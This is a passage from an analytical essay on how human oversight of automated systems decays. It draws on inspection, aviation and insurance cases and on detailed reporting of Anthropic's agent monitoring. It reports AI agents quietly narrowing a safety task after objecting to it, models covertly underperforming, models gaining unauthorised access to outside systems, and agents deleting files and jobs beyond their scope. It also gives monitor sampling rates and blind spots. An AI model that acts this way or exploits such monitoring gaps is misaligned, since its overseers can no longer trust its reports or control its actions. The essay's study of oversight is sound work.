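|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 32 | 1 | 96% | 52% |
| Normal | 80 | 2 | 95% | 23% |
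| Tightened | 80 | 1 | 81% | 9% |

Inspection starts at the normal level. The buyer may move to reduced inspection after a run of accepted batches (ten, in the last military version) if production is steady and the responsible authority agrees. One rejected batch returns inspection to normal. If the buyer rejects two batches within any five in a row, the buyer tightens inspection until five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting deliveries until the supplier has improved the process.

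Reduced inspection saves 60 percent of the work and hardly affects a good supplier, but it is much worse than normal inspection at stopping bad batches. If the supplier's error rate rises to 5 percent, about half the batches fail even under reduced inspection. A failed batch restores normal inspection, so the return takes only about two batches on average. A manager who cuts an audit because recent results look good has no rule for reversing the cut.

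An organisation could apply these rules to an AI system by treating each day's output as a batch and holding it until the audit is finished. If the items take effect immediately, a failed batch can still trigger repairs and heavier auditing. The organisation should treat a new model like a new supplier and restart auditing at the normal level.

### Poultry and pork inspection

US law requires a federal inspector to examine every poultry carcass. Over the past three decades, the Food Safety and Inspection Service has let plants take over more of the work while inspectors verify the result. Under the older Streamlined Inspection System, four inspectors share a line of 140 chickens a minute, and each examines 35 a minute. Under the New Poultry Inspection System of 2014, plant employees first remove unacceptable birds and trim others. One inspector at the end of the line then looks at every bird,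 and other inspectors check 10-bird samples away from the line.

| Arrangement | Birds per inspector per minute | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|
| Streamlined Inspection System | 35 | 1.7 |
| New system, ordinary limit | 140 | 0.43 |
| New system, limit with a waiver | 175 | 0.34 |

FSIS argues in *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) that an inspector can work faster because sorted birds are more likely to pass. That is reasonable, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that an inspector who rarely sees defects will miss a larger share of them. FSIS gives no catch rate for inspectors at any of these speeds.

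The waivers that FSIS introduced in 2018 were somewhat like switching rules. To run at up to 175 birds a minute, a plant needed a year under the new system, good Salmonella results and 120 days without serious violations. It had to test for Salmonella at least weekly and share the results. If it stopped meeting the conditions, FSIS could limit it to 140 birds a minute again. The conditions had some effect, since 2 of the 20 plants that had run at the higher speed since the original pilot did not qualify for the new waivers.

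In March 2025 the USDA, the department that includes FSIS, extended the existing waivers and announced rules to make the higher speeds permanent. The February 2026 proposal would allow 175 birds a minute at every chicken plant in the new system and drop the conditions a plant must meet to run at that speed. Inspectors could still slow a line if a plant lost control of contamination.

FSIS relies partly on a study of 97 plants in 2018 and 2019, which found no significant increase in Salmonella or recorded violations at plants with waivers. However, only plants with good records could get waivers, and several that had them ran at 160 birds a minute or less. Inspectors also can't see Salmonella, so the study provides evidence about hygiene in the plants but not about how many visible defects an inspector notices in a third of a second.

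Pig lines run more slowly, at up to 1,106 pigs an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. In 2019 FSIS abolished this limit for plants whose employees do the sorting. A federal court restored it in 2021 because the agency had invited comments on worker safety and then failed to consider them. Six plants have since run at higher speeds under trial waivers, the fastest at up to 1,450 pigs an hour, or one every 2.5 seconds. In February 2026 FSIS proposed abolishing the limit again.

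The North Carolina Department of Agriculture's *Swine Inspection Procedures* (2026) lists nine steps for inspecting the internal organs alone, including turning over the lungs and the liver. An inspector who did all nine in 2.5 seconds would have less than 0.3 seconds for each.

FSIS reports that inspectors at the six trial plants recorded violations of general sanitation rules in 0.73 percent of checks, compared with 5.86 percent at similar plants under traditional inspection. They recorded 11 violations in 25,821 checks on the humane handling of animals, and the agency revoked no waivers. Like a high approval rate, these figures could mean that the plants were good or that the checks missed many violations. The plants also needed a good record to join the trial. The plants' Salmonella tests are better evidence because they do not depend on what an inspector notices, although the plants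 collected the samples themselves. On average, 1.63 percent of samples were positive, almost the same as in the national survey of 2010 and 2011.

Under the pork proposal, these plants could leave the programme that requires them to share such results with FSIS. All pork plants would still have to test for microbes. But the Safe Food Coalition (2026), a group of consumer organisations, objects that the 2019 rule already replaced Salmonella standards for whole carcasses with tests that each plant chooses. If plants choose different tests, it is harder to compare the plants or notice a national trend.

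FSIS has also made the examination of each pig less thorough. According to The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, a final rule of May 2026 ended routine cutting of lymph nodes and handling of organs, leaving a mainly visual inspection. The rule took effect on 20 July, and FSIS dropped the same steps for the plants' own sorters. The agency pointed out that inspectors condemn few pigs, but like a short list of violations, this could mean either that there are few problems or that inspectors miss them. FSIS also argued that cutting and handling can spread bacteria from one carcass to the next, which does not depend on how well inspectors detect disease.

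### Aircraft certification at Boeing

Aircraft manufacturers also do much of their own certification. The FAA authorises a unit within a company to act for the agency, for example by issuing the airworthiness certificate that each new aircraft needs. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* cites a government report which found that manufacturers do more than 90 percent of the certification work on new aircraft and parts.

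By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' report on a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The delegated work included plans that covered MCAS, the flight control software involved in the crashes of 2018 and 2019. The auditors criticised the FAA for lacking a robust way to direct its oversight towards the greatest risks. This criticism matters more than the percentage, because if the FAA had kept a random 13 percent of the plans, it would still have had an 87 percent chance of missing any particular one. To catch a single catastrophic design error, officials have to recognise which parts are most dangerous and examine those.

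In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. Taking back final approval did not solve those problems. On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier (Department of Transportation OIG, 2024). The FAA must have certified it, since Boeing could not issue certificates for the MAX then. A final check of a finished aircraft can easily miss a fault that later assembly has covered.

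The FAA began to return this authority on 29 September 2025, according to AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks, while the FAA watched production more closely, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. The FAA could in principle compare the faults that later appeared in the two groups of aircraft. But Boeing knew in advance whose week it was and might have held a doubtful aircraft for one of its own weeks, so the aircraft the FAA certified were not a random sample.

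When the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing certificates, it said its inspectors would spend more time identifying risks earlier in manufacturing. The door plug accident supports this choice, because an inspector on the assembly line is more likely to see a fault before other parts hide it. Whether safety improves depends on how many of the hours saved on certificates the FAA spends on the line.

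## Monitoring after the fact

In after-the-fact monitoring, people investigate only when logs, complaints or results show a sign of trouble, whereas an auditor opens randomly chosen items even when nothing seems wrong.

In live supervision, by contrast, a person watches the system while it works and can interrupt it. Billings's pilot under management by exception was a live supervisor, and so is a programmer who lets a coding agent run without approvals but follows its actions on screen. If the programmer goes to lunch and reads the log afterwards, the oversight becomes after-the-fact monitoring, even though no setting has changed.

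### Noticing, delay and reversibility

The value of monitoring depends on how likely someone is to notice the harm, how long that takes, and how much of it they can still undo by then.

Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 customer records by mistake. The company keeps backups for 30 days, and restoring them within that time undoes all the harm. If the chance of someone noticing is the same each day and the average delay is *D* days, the chance that they notice in time is

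1 − e^(−30/*D*)

Now suppose a different agent emails a customer's medical file to a stranger once a week. The company can apologise, but it cannot make the stranger forget the file. However soon someone notices, monitoring undoes none of the harm from the first email and can only stop later ones. On average, the number of files the agent sends before someone notices is

1 ÷ (1 − e^(−7/*D*))

| Average delay | Chance of restoring the deleted records | Medical files sent before someone notices |
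|---|---|---|
| 3 days | nearly 100% | 1.1 |
| 10 days | 95% | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 63% | 4.8 |
| 90 days | 28% | 13.4 |

These figures assume that someone eventually notices every deletion. If 4 in 10 are never noticed, the company with a 10-day delay restores the records only 57 percent of the time.

The relevant delay lasts until someone acts, which may be long after the first alert. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. If the company with the deleted records took that long, it would have a 36 percent chance of restoring them. Anthropic considers a response that takes days too slow for agents.

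The damage that one failure could do also grows as companies give agents more access, even though failures have become less likely. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

### Whether a misbehaving model gives monitors a second chance

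In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relies on after-the-fact monitoring mainly for threats it can recover from. It argues that a model that attacked the company's systems once would probably do so several times, giving monitors several chances to notice.

Suppose a model has *k* good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it attacks exactly once is *k·p*·(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). This chance is highest when *p* = 1/*k*, where it is about 37 percent for large *k*. Anthropic concludes that even a model attacking at this rate would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

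The calculation is correct but gives little support to the claim that one attack would probably be followed by another. At this rate, the model never attacks in 37 percent of cases, attacks once in 37 percent and attacks more than once in 26 percent. Among the cases with any attack, 58 percent have exactly one, and that share is higher at lower rates. Monitors can therefore count on a second chance only if the model attacks fairly often, and a second chance helps only if the first attack did no permanent harm.

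Unlike checking items individually, monitoring can reveal patterns across many of them. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's second Risk Report, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none.

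### From approving actions to watching the agent

The best record of people moving from approval to monitoring is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

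More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than neglect. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interruptions show that experienced users were paying some attention part of the time.

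Whether they were watching for harmful actions is less clear. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

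Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but most of these reasons concern getting the work done. A user can tell that an agent is slow without reading any of its commands. The study did not measure how many harmful actions occurred or what share users stopped, so it cannot show that interrupting works better than approving.

The rise from 5 to 9 percent may also overstate how much more closely users supervised the agent. An agent that does not pause for approval can do more in one turn. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, 9 percent of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than before. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It adds that Claude Code's default settings steered new users towards approval, which could explain part of the shift.

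The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much individual users changed. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help.

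Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. A model classified only 0.8 percent of them, about 8,000, as irreversible, based on the context of each action and without access to the customer's whole system. An action that is reversible at first, such as deleting a file that has a backup, may also be permanent by the time anyone notices it.

The study recommends that regulators ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, supports the doubts about approval. But a rule that relies on monitoring also needs evidence that the people watching catch harmful actions.

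Some users no longer watch their agents live. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A manager at Garner Health said that employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours. Vorwerck wrote the article for Anthropic about satisfied customers, so it shows that some people work this way but not how many.

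An automated check still blocks some actions in these sessions. The engineer can also review the three pull requests before accepting them, but if a command run at 2 a.m. did damage that isn't visible in the code, the engineer will find out only from a log or from the consequences.

### Alerts that nobody investigates

Monitoring can decay when a team raises the alert threshold to reduce noise, when alerts arrive faster than people can investigate them, or when nobody has the job of reading the records.

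For years, security teams at large companies have received more alerts than they can investigate. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 practitioners, whose organisations investigated 37 percent of their daily alerts. Teams have to close the rest unread or stop generating them, because the backlog would otherwise grow every day.

In another survey from the same year, by Prophet Security, 250 security professionals reported leaving an average of 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated, compared with 63 percent in the Ponemon survey (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). Both surveys asked people about their own work instead of counting alerts, and both sponsors have products to sell. Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey, makes an AI platform for security teams (TechSpective, 2026).

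In the Prophet survey, 60 percent of respondents said that an alert nobody investigated had later become a serious incident. This is the share of respondents, not the share of ignored alerts. A team that ignores 100,000 alerts a year would answer yes even if only one of them had become a serious incident.

These surveys don't show that scrutiny is declining. The share of alerts left uninvestigated fell to 28 percent from 40 percent a year earlier, when Prophet surveyed nearly 300 people (Kohgadai, 2025, *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*). The drop might reflect the spread of AI tools that investigate alerts, or just a different group of respondents.

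Some of the low-severity alerts that teams learn to skip to save time are real threats. The Hacker News (2026) reports vendor data in which nearly 1 percent of confirmed incidents began as such alerts. It estimates that an average organisation, with about 450,000 alerts a year, misses 54 real threats this way, or about one a week. The article describes these 54 as 1 percent of all alerts, but that would be 4,500. The figure makes sense only as 1 percent of confirmed incidents, of which there would be about 5,400.

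Many organisations also collect records without deciding how to use them. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 42 percent of security centres put all their incoming data into one system with no plan for retrieving or analysing it, according to Channel Post MEA's *42% Of SOCs Lack Strategy For Managing Incoming Data*. Stored records can help an investigation after an incident, but storing them does not alert anyone to the incident.

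### Body-camera footage

Police departments bought body cameras partly to hold officers to account, which requires somebody to watch the footage. Axios' *Philadelphia Police body camera footage remains largely unreviewed* (2023) reports that the city's police had collected 560,000 hours of footage since 2015. The department could not say how much anyone had reviewed in cases where there was no complaint against an officer.

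Experts told Axios that the "gold standard" is for supervisors to audit at least 10 percent of footage, which would be 56,000 hours. The department's 14 footage auditors could watch that much in a little over two years if each spent 1,800 hours a year on nothing else, so lack of time was probably not the only obstacle.

Department policy also limited review. Supervisors could not review footage solely to find wrongdoing, and to examine a particular officer's recordings they needed permission and a good cause, such as a complaint, a crash or an injury. Officers bookmarked points of interest in their own footage to help supervisors find important moments, so they influenced what their reviewers would look at.

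Officers may never have recorded some of the most useful footage. Between 2018 and 2022, more than 1,000 officers failed to turn on their cameras or broke other camera rules. Public defenders who reviewed 60 cases from one district found only six recordings of people before officers handcuffed them.

Systematic review of footage can reveal problems. In 2021, an audit of more than 300 gun-arrest cases found discrepancies with the footage, and the department took 13 officers off the streets. But reviewers have to look while the footage still exists. Before 2020, Philadelphia could destroy unflagged videos after 30 days, and it destroyed 845,000 of them before it began keeping everything. Fan studied camera policies in the largest US cities and found that departments keep footage for much less time when it is not evidence in a case, and that some limit its use for evaluating or disciplining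 officers.

FOX 7 Austin's *City audit shows APD supervisors are not reviewing body camera footage* describes the same failure in Austin, Texas. Eric Umansky, a journalist who investigated body cameras, told PBS that when police alone control the footage, they have often failed to use it to discipline officers. Reviewing more footage would not solve that problem, because someone outside the department would need the authority to act on it. None of these reports compares the share of footage reviewed at two dates, so they are evidence that scrutiny is low, but not that it has declined.

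### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

AI companies use agents for much of their internal work and rely on other AI models to monitor those agents. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its monitors examine logged activity afterward, at rates that vary with the kind of traffic. ai.rud.is lists the rates given in the August 2026 Risk Report.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
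|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning from common agent programs | Output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions with real effects in common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

A low sampling rate matters less if bad behaviour continues over many exchanges. If the monitor selects each exchange independently at a rate of 25 percent, it has a 90 percent chance of reading at least one of eight. At 0.2 percent, the chance is 1.6 percent. A destructive command may take only one exchange, and the monitor would usually not read it at either rate.

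Most flags never reach a person. According to Anthropic's April update, the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs flagged about 1 percent of internal traffic, and a second automated stage discarded 95 percent of those flags, leaving about 5 in every 10,000 exchanges. Software then summarises the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 a week across all monitors.

Anthropic tested the second stage by inserting five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic. Four reached the researchers' list, but with only five cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent. In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on. Anthropic thinks this was because that stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

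In another case, the agent was not monitored at all. An employee gave it an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agents it started deleted many jobs. According to ai.rud.is, people found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but Anthropic has no monitoring record to check.

Anthropic also learns about problems from staff who review Claude's work and from users who complain by email, in the app or on social media. These reports can reveal problems the monitors were not looking for, but only if someone can see their effects.

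### Three days, three months and eleven months

Individual incidents show how long Anthropic can take to notice a problem. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), another blogger's account of the August report, describes a group of Claude agents that shared a notebook during a safety experiment. One agent objected that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, worked only on improving old ones, and recorded this decision in the notebook. Other agents did the same. The automated scores still looked normal. People discovered the change three days later, when someone thought progress was slow and read the notebook.

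Nobody had hidden the evidence, but the scores people watched did not measure whether the agents were doing the whole task. OpenAI has reported a similar problem, in which its monitors mostly missed a model's covert underperformance on some safety research.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed a more serious case, in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The US congressman Casar (2026), citing Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter, wrote that the first incident happened in April and that the company began its review about three months later, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

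The review covered 141,006 test runs (Fortune, 2026). If each of the three incidents involved one run, a random 1 percent sample would have had only a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Anthropic had saved the transcripts, however, and published its findings a week after it began looking. The records were good enough to reveal the intrusions, but nobody had searched them for this kind of problem before the review.

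The August Risk Report argues that monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour by Anthropic's models. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company did not notice these intrusions until another company's disclosure prompted a search. This is a strong objection to general confidence in Anthropic's monitoring, but a weaker one for its internal coding agents, which it watched more closely. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents and added a check that can stop a test while it is running.

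The longest of these gaps lasted eleven months. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flags, so reviewers received no alerts and could easily have assumed that nothing was wrong.

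Because Anthropic had kept the conversations, it could later use a model to search them. The model marked 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little harm, though staff did not read conversations that the model failed to flag. If someone had obtained dangerous instructions in 2025, finding the conversation a year later would have been too late to keep the instructions from them.

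People can also see a warning and fail to act on it. Casar writes that an OpenAI team observed unauthorised communication by the company's models in late May 2026, but that nobody escalated its significance. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

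## Whether each form gives way to a lighter one

Many people who study AI agents expect human oversight to keep getting lighter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, describes a familiar progression in which a person first approves each action, then watches a stream of actions, and finally receives a summary afterwards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot scheme against their developers. It calls expanding autonomy and contracting oversight "a predictable organisational dynamic" that takes active countermeasures to resist.

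The argument behind this expectation has five premises:

1. As a system improves, errors become rarer and the volume of work grows.
2. Reviewers respond by examining each item less.
3. The organisation sees a high approval rate and the cost of its reviewers, but not the catch rate.
4. It therefore adopts a lighter form of oversight.
5. Nothing moves it back until a visible failure.

The second premise describes decay and the fourth describes a shift. A shift can also happen without decay, for example if people find approval prompts annoying from the first day.

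### Rarer errors and more work

There is good evidence that volume is growing. The software company that set out to double its output tripled its volume of code changes, and teams at Google use agents for a growing share of their coding. Competition adds to the pressure. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind". Lighter oversight may itself increase volume. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though the more productive programmers may have adopted it first.

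A lower error rate does not always mean fewer errors. If the rate halves while the volume triples, the number of errors rises by half. Some errors also have causes that a better model does not remove. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the agent's software had shortened the record of a long session and dropped the user's instructions from the context, the text the model works from, so even a more capable model could not have followed them.

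### Whether reviewers examine less

The evidence that the second premise holds within a single session is fairly strong. Anthropic's testers refused a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than at the start. Interviews suggest how this can happen. People told Dissanayake and colleagues that under time pressure they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI system had produced its output, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, found complacency about automation in experts as well as novices, and found that training did little to prevent it.

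The evidence that scrutiny declines over months is much weaker. The 400 reviewers on GitHub approved more and commented less, but nobody measured whether the code had improved. Ancker and colleagues found no decline in clinicians' responses to a new alert. In several other cases, such as search warrants in Utah, scrutiny may have been low from the start and so had little room to fall.

A reviewer may also have good reason to examine less, for example because errors have become rarer or little is at stake.

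Programmers may also be moving their attention to the planning stage rather than withdrawing it. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission requests, which could mean they settle the important questions before the work starts. This works only if the agent follows the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. In 50 of the 290 file reports, the model sometimes understood the task but exceeded its scope. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code.

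### What the organisation sees

An overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of decision. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's agreement before treatment. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the insurer UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care (rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay) in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Over the same period, its denial rate for all requests, the only rate that was public, rose from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

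The company was testing new software during this period. In April 2021, a committee heard that a tool which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence saved six to ten minutes per request, and that a second tool had led reviewers to deny more requests. The next month, members worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates". Time, denials and cost were easy to measure, but it was harder to establish whether the additional denials were correct. The minutes attributed them to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That would mean review had improved, but confirming it would require an independent re-review.

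The best objection to the third premise is that organisations can learn about their errors if they want to. Anthropic measured its testers' catch rate, and insurers learn about mistakes from appeals. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12 percent of these, and more than 80 percent of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed over 300,000 denials, or about one in ten.

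In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A company that can predict successful appeals knows a lot about where its decisions are weak. The third premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about incentives, that organisations often have no strong reason to measure the catch rate or act on it, particularly when the errors harm other people.

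### Users who switched off the prompts

The clearest record of a shift comes from figures Anthropic published for June 2026 on the settings of people who use Claude Code from the command line.

| Setting | Share |
|---|---|
| User has written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% of active users |
| Rule allows any shell command | 5% |
| Rule allows any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad | 43% |
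| User has bypassed all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Session starts with all prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

A narrow rule can be sensible because it saves users from approving the same harmless test repeatedly. But if the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets the agent run almost anything.

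The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. That growth has to slow, since at that pace the share would reach 100 percent in about a year. The growth also does not show that users were becoming less careful. A rule counts until the user deletes it, so the share can rise even if people write new rules no faster than before. Still, users who write a rule choose to remove a class of commands from human review until they delete it. In Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy, more experienced users also used automatic approval more.

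Anthropic then replaced manual approval with auto mode as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August 2026. It initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, but said it planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Users who had pinned another default kept it, though some saw a one-time offer to switch.

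This sequence only partly fits the fourth premise. As the premise predicts, Anthropic cited the 97 percent approval rate and the burden of constant prompts. But it also compared the catch rates of the two forms of oversight before changing the default, and it was responding to what its users already did as much as it was influencing them.

In other industries, nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that a person currently stays in the loop, and many expected a similar shift to supervision later. One from the energy industry planned to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The interviews cannot show whether companies will carry out these plans.

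*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that speed will force a move to lighter oversight, because when an AI system can repair a security flaw in seconds, waiting for a person's approval is "not a safeguard but a bottleneck".

Organisations do not always choose lighter oversight when it would be cheaper or faster, though. A participant in the same interviews who works on defence surveillance said that national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, so the company cannot move to lighter supervision however good the technology becomes. An organisation may also keep an expensive review because it saves more money than it costs. According to the Senate subcommittee, the insurer CVS considered requiring fewer prior authorizations but "de-prioritized" the plan because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Its reviewers were checking doctors' requests rather than an AI system,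 but the case suggests that the fourth premise is most likely to hold, and oversight to get lighter, where the organisation pays for the reviewers and other people bear the consequences of errors.

### Reports of damaged files

The 290 file reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 coding agents, show what can go wrong after a shift. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Failures of user review contributed to the problems in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user received a prompt that did not explain what the command would do. Some reports involve both.

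One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The user needed this lighter oversight for one job, but it stayed in place afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

The reports cannot show how much automatic approval increases the risk. It appears in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 percent, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts bypassed. If the rate were similar for other agents, automatic approval would be about as common in the reports as in ordinary use. But the reports cover other products and mostly an earlier period, and people who switch off the prompts may run longer sessions or be less likely to complain publicly when something breaks. Weaknesses in the agents' own software contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the model to 168, so failures of user review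 were the least common of the three kinds of cause.

### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

Management can also weaken oversight while leaving its form unchanged. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. naviHealth's nH Predict algorithm compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million earlier patients to predict how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

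Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described one case in an article reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. In 2019, the algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of treatment. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes showed she could not dress or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three more weeks.

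Company documents obtained by STAT show how naviHealth limited disagreement with its algorithm. In 2022, it told case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to 1 percent, Ars Technica reported. Those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, and one former case manager said naviHealth fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024), the company's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that patients needed more time.

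STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards describes the 1 percent figure as an overall target, so a case manager could presumably offset a long stay with a short one. If a case manager has 100 patients with an average predicted stay of 16.6 days, the 3 percent target allows about 50 extra days in total, and the 1 percent target allows about 17. Three patients who each need an extra week would put the case manager over the 1 percent target unless other patients left earlier than predicted.

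An alert, skilled and well-informed case manager under this target may recognise that a prediction is wrong and still approve it to keep their job. More time per patient would not help. Oversight did not shift to a lighter form, because a person still handled every case, but the narrower target made their approval closer to nominal.

The company rejects this account. naviHealth told STAT that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations", that it is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide on admissions to nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these admissions rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The timing is suggestive, but the subcommittee's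 staff did not establish whether the algorithm or human discretion caused the increase.

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the algorithm has a 90 percent error rate, because over 90 percent of denials are reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Neither figure is a good measure of the algorithm. As with Cigna, the reversal rate covers only the denials that patients chose to appeal. The 0.2 percent comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

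The judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealthcare to hand over documents on whether nH Predict was meant to replace physicians' decisions, on how the company rewarded its staff, and on its internal AI Review Board. The order leaves open whether the tool actually decided coverage.

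### The case for a lighter form

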